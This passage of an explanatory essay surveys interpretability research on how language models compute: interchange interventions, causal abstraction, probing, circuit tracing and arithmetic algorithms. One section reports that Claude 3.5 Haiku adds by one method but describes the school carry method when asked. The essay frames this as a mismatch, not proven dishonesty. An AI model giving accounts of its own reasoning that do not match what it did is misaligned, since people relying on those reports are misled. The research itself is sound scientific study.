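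Hu and colleagues then compared these measures with human behaviour. Fifty-six people typed the names of capitals while a program recorded every keystroke, including corrections. For the animal task, the data came from an earlier study that had tracked the mouse movements of 108 people choosing a category. In many cases, but not all, adding the measures taken across the layers predicted people's response times, hesitations and accuracy better than the model's final probabilities alone. Larger models were not always better at this, and on the animal task they were worse.

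This match is harder to explain as imitation than the match with trace length. Human text contains no record of what the middle layers of a network should favour, and training to predict the next token scores only the final output. A model is therefore unlikely to imitate people by calculating when its answer should settle, and the effect is probably incidental.

The shift from "Chicago" to "Springfield" across the layers may still be a by-product of several different processes. "Chicago" is the more common word, so the early layers might favour it for that reason, before the model has used the question at all. As with response times in Townsend's problem, the shift also fits both a quick guess followed by a correction and two processes that start together, if the one that favours Chicago takes effect sooner.

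The logit lens could also be misleading about the middle layers, which may not represent answers in the form that the last layer uses. Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis with a version of the lens trained to correct for this, for the models that had one, and got similar results. This makes a misreading less likely, but it doesn't show whether the later layers use the early preference for Chicago or whether the model would have arrived at Springfield in the same way without it.

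## Same answers, different computations: evidence from inside the model

Researchers can test whether the early preference for Chicago affects a model's answer if they intervene, which means changing a state inside the model and seeing what happens to the output. They could not learn this by watching more layers. Psychologists can rarely intervene like this on a person, but anyone with a network's weights can do it thousands of times and undo each change.

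### Moving a state from one run to another

Suppose a model adds three numbers, a, b and c, and we suspect that it computes (a + b) + c. Then a + b would be an intermediate variable, a value the algorithm computes on the way to its answer. We also think we know which state holds it. To check, we run the model on 2 + 3 + 4, where a + b is 5 and the answer is 9, and on 6 + 1 + 9, where a + b is 7 and the answer is 16. Then we rerun the first problem, but replace the state we suspect holds a + b with the same state from the second problem and let the model finish. If we are right, it should add 4 to 7 and answer 11.

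Neither problem has that answer, and other ideas about the state predict different ones:

| What the moved state holds | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| a + b | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| a | 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 |
| b | 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 |
| c | 2 + 3 + 9 = 14 |
| b + c | 2 + 10 = 12 |
| The total | 16 |
| Nothing that the model uses | 9 |

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call this an interchange intervention. It sets the state to a value that the network produces on some other input. If we chose the value ourselves, we might put the network in a condition that never occurs in normal use, and its behaviour there could mislead us.

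The experimenter has to choose the problems carefully, because if the second one had been 6 + 1 + 4, a state that held the total would also have produced 11. Even with well-chosen numbers, a state that holds a and b separately, without adding them, would produce 11 too, because the later layers would add 6, 1 and 4. To rule this out, we could compare problems that begin with 6 + 1 and 5 + 2, since a state that holds only the sum of a and b should be the same for both.

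One swap could succeed by luck, so researchers make many and report how often the network's answer matches the algorithm's. The theory behind the test is called causal abstraction. We can change the network, run it, and translate the result into the algorithm's terms. Or we can translate the change first, make it in the algorithm, and run the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if both methods give the same result for every change in a chosen set. In the example, moving the state in the network and setting a + b to 7 in the algorithm both give 11.

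Causal abstraction is a looser relation than strong equivalence, which pairs states one to one. It lets many states of the network count as "a + b is 7", and it disregards whatever else the network is doing. But it requires much more than matching outputs, because corresponding changes inside the two systems must also have corresponding effects.

### Reading a value and using it

Reading a network's internal states is easier than changing them, and researchers often do it by training a small classifier, called a probe, to work out some value from those states. If a probe can tell from a state that a + b is 5, the state contains that information, but the model may not use it. A powerful enough probe might even do the addition itself, if the state holds a and b separately.

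Geiger and colleagues therefore say that a state represents something only if it carries the information, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can be wrong. The interchange intervention tests the second and third conditions together by making the state indicate 7 when the first two numbers add up to 5, then checking whether the final answer is wrong by exactly 2.

*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) shows how a network can contain information without using it. Lovering and Pavlick gave image-recognition networks pictures from 18 made-up classes, each combining a layout, a shape and a type of edge. A "dax", for example, had smooth ovals in a horizontal row. Probes could usually read these properties from the networks' states, even for classes the probes had not been trained on. Lovering and Pavlick could also remove one property,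 such as layout, while leaving the others mostly readable.

Classification accuracy stayed far above chance after the layout was removed, although the removal should have made it impossible to tell apart classes that differed only in layout. One explanation Lovering and Pavlick suggest is that the networks represented "oval" and "horizontal" separately but chose labels using only a further state for the whole combination. If so, a probe would have found separate parts even though the networks classified each picture as a whole.

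The other explanation is that the removal failed. The method deleted only the most prominent direction representing the layout, and the classifier may have used what was left. Deleting more directions damaged everything, including the properties that should have survived. The negative result is therefore weaker evidence than a successful swap would have been, because a faulty method is very unlikely to produce a specific new answer.

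### Two routes to a two-step answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for intermediate variables in language models. They used 18 two-step tasks, such as finding a word's opposite and translating it into Spanish ("bogus" to "authentic" to "auténtico"). Other tasks were to find the birth year of a film's director, or to add 100 to a number and double the result. The prompt gave ten examples of inputs and final answers without naming the steps, and the model had to give the answer for a new input directly.

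Models that could do both steps separately could still fail the whole task. Llama 3 3B, a small open model, failed 20% to 100% of the items whose steps it could do separately, depending on the task. Larger models did better, but even a version with 405 billion weights failed some of these items.

Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens to see how the model got its right answers. On the Spanish task, the English opposite became prominent in the middle layers before the Spanish word replaced it. On the film task, the director's name never appeared, although the model produced the right year. In 82% of cases, the signal for an intermediate value was either strong or almost absent. The strength of this signal was only weakly related to accuracy across tasks (r² = 0.22), so a high score did not indicate which route the model was using.

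The lens may have shown no director because the model went straight from the film to the year, or because it represented the director in a form the lens can't show. Khandelwal and Pavlick therefore moved states between tasks that shared a first step. For example, we could take the state that seems to hold "small" while the model finds the German for the opposite of "big", and move it into a run where the model is finding the Spanish for the opposite of "hot". If the state holds only the opposite, the model should answer "pequeño" ("small") instead of "frío" ("cold").

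On average, the score for the original answer fell by 0.95, and the score for the answer that the two-step algorithm predicts rose by 0.20. But the score for the German answer also rose, by 0.24. The moved state therefore seems to have carried the opposite, along with either the German word or something about translating into German. The effects were smaller for tasks about companies and their products, and smaller still where the lens had shown no intermediate value. In the arithmetic tasks, the swap mainly transferred the other problem's final answer, like the state in the table that holds the total. The evidence for a two-step route is therefore good for opposites and translation, but weaker for the other tasks.

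The best predictor of the route was how the model's token vectors represent inputs and answers. A model has one vector for each token it reads and another for each token it can produce. For some tasks, adding the same fixed vector to any input's vector gives a result close to the right answer's vector. The better this worked for a task, the weaker the signs of an intermediate value (r² = 0.65). Four other models gave similar results, though the relation was much weaker (r² = 0.30) when Khandelwal and Pavlick replaced the logit lens with another method of reading the internal states.

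They suggest that a model treats a relation as a single basic operation when training has given it a good direct representation of that relation, and combines steps when it hasn't. This is plausible, but it rests on a correlation across about a dozen tasks. They also did not test whether the two-step route generalises better, as one would expect it to. One test would be to train the model to treat a different person as the director of a certain film. A model that goes through the director should then give the new director's year of birth, while one that goes straight from the film to the year should still give the original director's.

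A model can also use both routes for the same answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They traced its steps using a method from *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues. The method uses a substitute model that is easier to interpret. It has 30 million components, which often respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas.

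The substitute suggested that Dallas activated Texas, and that Texas and "capital" together led to Austin. To test this in the real model, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the components for Texas and activated the ones for California, which they had found with a question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so there may be no single answer to whether a model "really" reasons in two steps, even for one question. Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published cases are a biased sample.

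### How a model adds, and how it says it adds

At school, people learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing down the 5, and carrying the 1 to the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku gets 95 differently. One route estimates the sum. Another works out only the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. If the first route narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, because it is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

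But when they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method, including the carried 1.

The model's description of how it adds is a computed effect. The model was trained on many explanations of addition, and it produces the kind a person would give, much as M3 produces delays that imitate a repeated adder. It learned from text how to explain sums, but it computes them with whatever procedure training produced for getting sums right, and nothing in that training required the explanation to match the procedure.

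The model may have no access to the steps it used, so this evidence does not show that it was dishonest. A model may still use the school method if we ask it to write out its working before it answers. It may then add the columns one at a time in the text, with each written digit becoming part of the input for the next. Here the description came after the answer, so it could not have helped to produce the answer.

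We could test whether the model's description of how it adds depends on the method it actually uses. If we disrupted the route that finds the last digit, the model would start to get sums wrong. A description based on the process should also change, perhaps by mentioning trouble with the last digit. If the model still described a faultless carry, that would be good evidence that the description does not draw on the process.

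#### Many narrow rules

In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argued that several open language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They found neurons that respond to simple patterns, such as a result between 150 and 180, and raise the probability of answers that fit. No single neuron determines the answer, but more neurons support the right answer than any other. For 36 + 59, one group raising the probability of numbers in the nineties and another raising that of numbers ending in 5 would be enough to produce 95.

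This resembles the account of Claude, though with many patchy rules in place of two fairly orderly routes. Whether such rules count as structured computation depends on what we mean by structured, although the title of their study, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, suggests that they don't. A rule about last digits has a modest kind of structure, because it picks out one part of each number and treats it the same way whatever the other digits are. It uses the same fact for 36 + 59, 46 + 29 and 86 + 19. But the rules don't provide a procedure that works for numbers of any length, so we should expect the model to fail where training supplied no rules, much as Lake and Baroni's network failed on rows of nine circles.

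#### Two ways to add on a clock

Small networks give clearer evidence, because researchers can work out nearly everything they do. Several groups have trained networks on modular addition, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 11 is 8. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that such a network had learned to represent numbers as angles and add the angles. On a clock face, 3 is at 90 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. These add up to 240 degrees, the position of 8.

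Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that networks with a slightly different design learned another method. They called the first method the clock and the second the pizza. The pizza method finds the point halfway between the two numbers on the clock face. For 3 and 5, that point is on the line that runs from 4 through the centre to 10. The halfway point for 2 and 6 is on the same line, and so is the one for 9 and 11. On a clock, all three pairs add up to 8. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the point is on.

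The two methods produce different patterns of confidence. In the pizza method, when the two numbers are far apart on the clock face, the halfway point is close to the centre, where the lines meet and are hard to tell apart. For 1 and 7, which are opposite each other, it is exactly at the centre and gives no information about the answer. Networks that use this method get round the problem by arranging the numbers on several circles in different orders, but they still tend to be more confident about some pairs than others, depending on the distance between the numbers. Zhong and colleagues used this tendency to tell the two kinds of network apart.

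An observer could in principle notice this pattern in the output probabilities without looking inside the model, but she would need to know it was worth looking for. Zhong and colleagues knew because they had already worked out the two algorithms.

The computations inside large models may be harder to identify. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark argued that GPT-J, one of the models in the study of heuristics, places numbers along a spiral and adds them by something like the clock method. The two accounts could describe the same process at different levels, since a neuron that responds to part of a spiral would look like a neuron with a narrow rule about certain numbers. They could also describe different parts of the model working in parallel.

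### Testing for structure directly

The arithmetic studies investigated how the network produced a given behaviour. Researchers can also start with a kind of structure and test whether the behaviour depends on it.

Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained small transformers from scratch to turn English sentences into Japanese or into logical forms. In training, phrases like "on the table" described only direct objects, but one test used them to describe indirect objects, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat". The trained networks got about half of these sentences right. Kumon and Yanaka then searched each network for a better-performing subnetwork, a selection of its existing connections, and found subnetworks that got 91% right.

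A score like that would normally suggest that the subnetwork had learned how phrases attach to nouns. To check, they removed information about grammar from its states, layer by layer, so that no simple classifier could recover it. In most cases, removing all information about where phrases begin and end, or which words depend on which, reduced accuracy almost to zero. But when they removed only the information about phrases attached to indirect objects, accuracy fell much less. They had expected accuracy to fall to zero if the subnetwork was applying a rule of grammar, so they concluded that it could also handle these sentences without relying on the relevant grammar.

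This conclusion is open to doubt. A general rule for attaching phrases to nouns might survive the narrower removal, because it would not need special information about indirect objects. The search for subnetworks also used some sentences of the tested kind, so it could have favoured connections that happened to suit those sentences. Another of their results is easier to interpret. When they added training sentences in which clauses described indirect objects, accuracy rose by about 40 percentage points. Most of that gain disappeared when they removed the information about phrases attached to indirect objects. The extra sentences therefore seem to have made the network rely more on grammar, rather than just giving it another shortcut.

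*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case so far for structured representations in language models. Smolensky had proposed building networks that represent structure by combining fillers, such as "John", with roles, such as lover. McCoy and colleagues asked whether ordinary training produces the same kind of representation.

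They first record the states at one place in a trained network. Next, they fit an equation that builds a vector for each input using only fillers and roles, so that its vectors match the recorded ones as closely as possible. Finally, they replace the network's own vectors with the equation's and check whether the outputs stay the same. In small networks that manipulate lists, and in seven language models, the behaviour changed little or not at all. They examined one of these models, GPT-OSS-20b, in detail on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language.

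A close enough copy of a state will produce the same output whatever the later layers do with it, so this result alone is weak evidence about how the network uses the parts. Two further results are stronger evidence. McCoy and colleagues edited the state for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by moving "clever" from the doctor's role to the lawyer's, and the network then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The equation also worked for combinations missing from the data they had fitted it to. For example, when they left out every sentence with "scientist" as its subject, it still produced the right states for such sentences. It would have failed on these sentences if the network had a separate, unrelated code for each pairing of word and role.

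The edits matter because Smolensky's totals don't show whether a network uses their structure or treats each total as a label with its own learned response. A network that used them as labels could still respond correctly to an edited total if it had also learned a response to the corresponding sentence, but this explanation becomes less plausible when edits work across many sentences. The method doesn't explain how the network builds these states, because the equation replaces that whole process. The network might apply one operation to every word, or it might reach the same arrangement through many narrow rules like those in arithmetic.

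### When the mapping does the work

All these methods need a map between the network's states and the parts of the algorithm, specifying, for example, which numbers inside the network count as a + b. In a trained network, a value is often spread across many neurons that also do other things, so researchers use a program to search for the best map. This search can introduce a new kind of error.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under fairly weak assumptions we can match any network to any algorithm if the map can be as complicated as we like. The main assumptions are that the network has a different state for every input, and that each possible output has a state that produces it.

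The swap that changes the answer to 2 + 3 + 4 from 9 to 11 shows how this can happen. A map could work out all three numbers in each problem from the network's state. It would get 6 and 1 from the second problem and add them to make 7, and get 4 from the first. To represent a + b as 7 and c as 4, it could then put the network into any state that produces the answer 11, such as the network's normal state for 3 + 4 + 4. The network would give the answer that the algorithm predicts, whatever its own method, because the map has already added 6 and 1.

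Sutter and colleagues confirmed that this can happen in practice. In their task, a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". With a flexible enough map, untrained networks with random weights matched a proposed algorithm for this task in 100% of swaps, even though they could not do the task.

This repeats John Anderson's argument about mental images, and the reply that translation takes extra work can also be made here. Sutter and colleagues found that the map could be simpler the longer they trained a language model. The map's complexity may therefore be informative even when its accuracy is not.

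Ambiguity also has sources other than a flexible map. Sutter and colleagues cite work by Méloux and others showing that researchers can match several different algorithms to one network.

### Restricting the mapping

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate and stretch the space of states but can't do much calculation themselves. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of items show the same relation, meaning that the items match in both pairs or differ in both. No group of neurons corresponded neatly to "the first pair matches", but rotating the space was enough to reveal a state that did.

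We don't know whether networks always store information in a way that a linear map can find. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that store each symbol in a sequence at a different scale, depending on its position. They knew of no case in which a large pretrained language model held an intermediate variable in a non-linear form, but researchers had mostly searched with linear maps. We may miss real structure if we allow only linear maps, but we will find structure everywhere if we allow any map. Sutter and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose a limit between these extremes.

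A linear map can also find a quantity that the network never computes. Suppose a network adds all three numbers in one step, without first computing a + b, and then has a state that holds the total and c. A linear map can still recover a + b from that state by subtracting c from the total. If we move this difference from the second problem to the first, the difference in the first becomes 7. Since c is still 4, the total becomes 11, and the network answers 11. The swap would succeed every time. Geiger and colleagues discuss a logic circuit with the same feature, and admit that many people would deny that it runs the algorithm they matched to it.

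In this case, the position of the state gives us better evidence. In most language models, each token takes information only from tokens before it, so when such a model reads "2 + 3 + 4", its states at the 3 can't contain the total. If the swap works there, the network isn't working backwards from the total. It could still be keeping a and b separate until later, so we would also have to compare 6 + 1 with 5 + 2.

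A second restriction is that the match should hold for inputs that weren't used to find the map. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments by Jing Huang and others with a model that judges whether a price lies between two others. If a state holds the result of the comparison, it should do so whether the prices are in dollars or Turkish lira. Huang and others found that variables of this kind helped to predict whether a model would answer correctly on unfamiliar versions of a task. A map that performs the computation itself is less likely to pass this test, because the researchers fitted it to one set of states and have no reason to expect it to fit others.

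Geiger and colleagues nevertheless think that even a complicated map can explain a single, narrowly defined behaviour, because we can use it to control the network. They want stricter limits when we use the explanation to predict what a system will do on new inputs. The choice of map then depends partly on what we want to predict, which some readers will find unsatisfying. It also remains unsettled when two maps predict equally well.

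Researchers can at least repeat their search on a copy of the network with random weights. If the map does almost as well there, the map itself is probably performing the computation. If it does much better on the trained network, training has created structure that the map captures, but as the example with the total and c shows, that structure may still implement a different algorithm from the one we had in mind.
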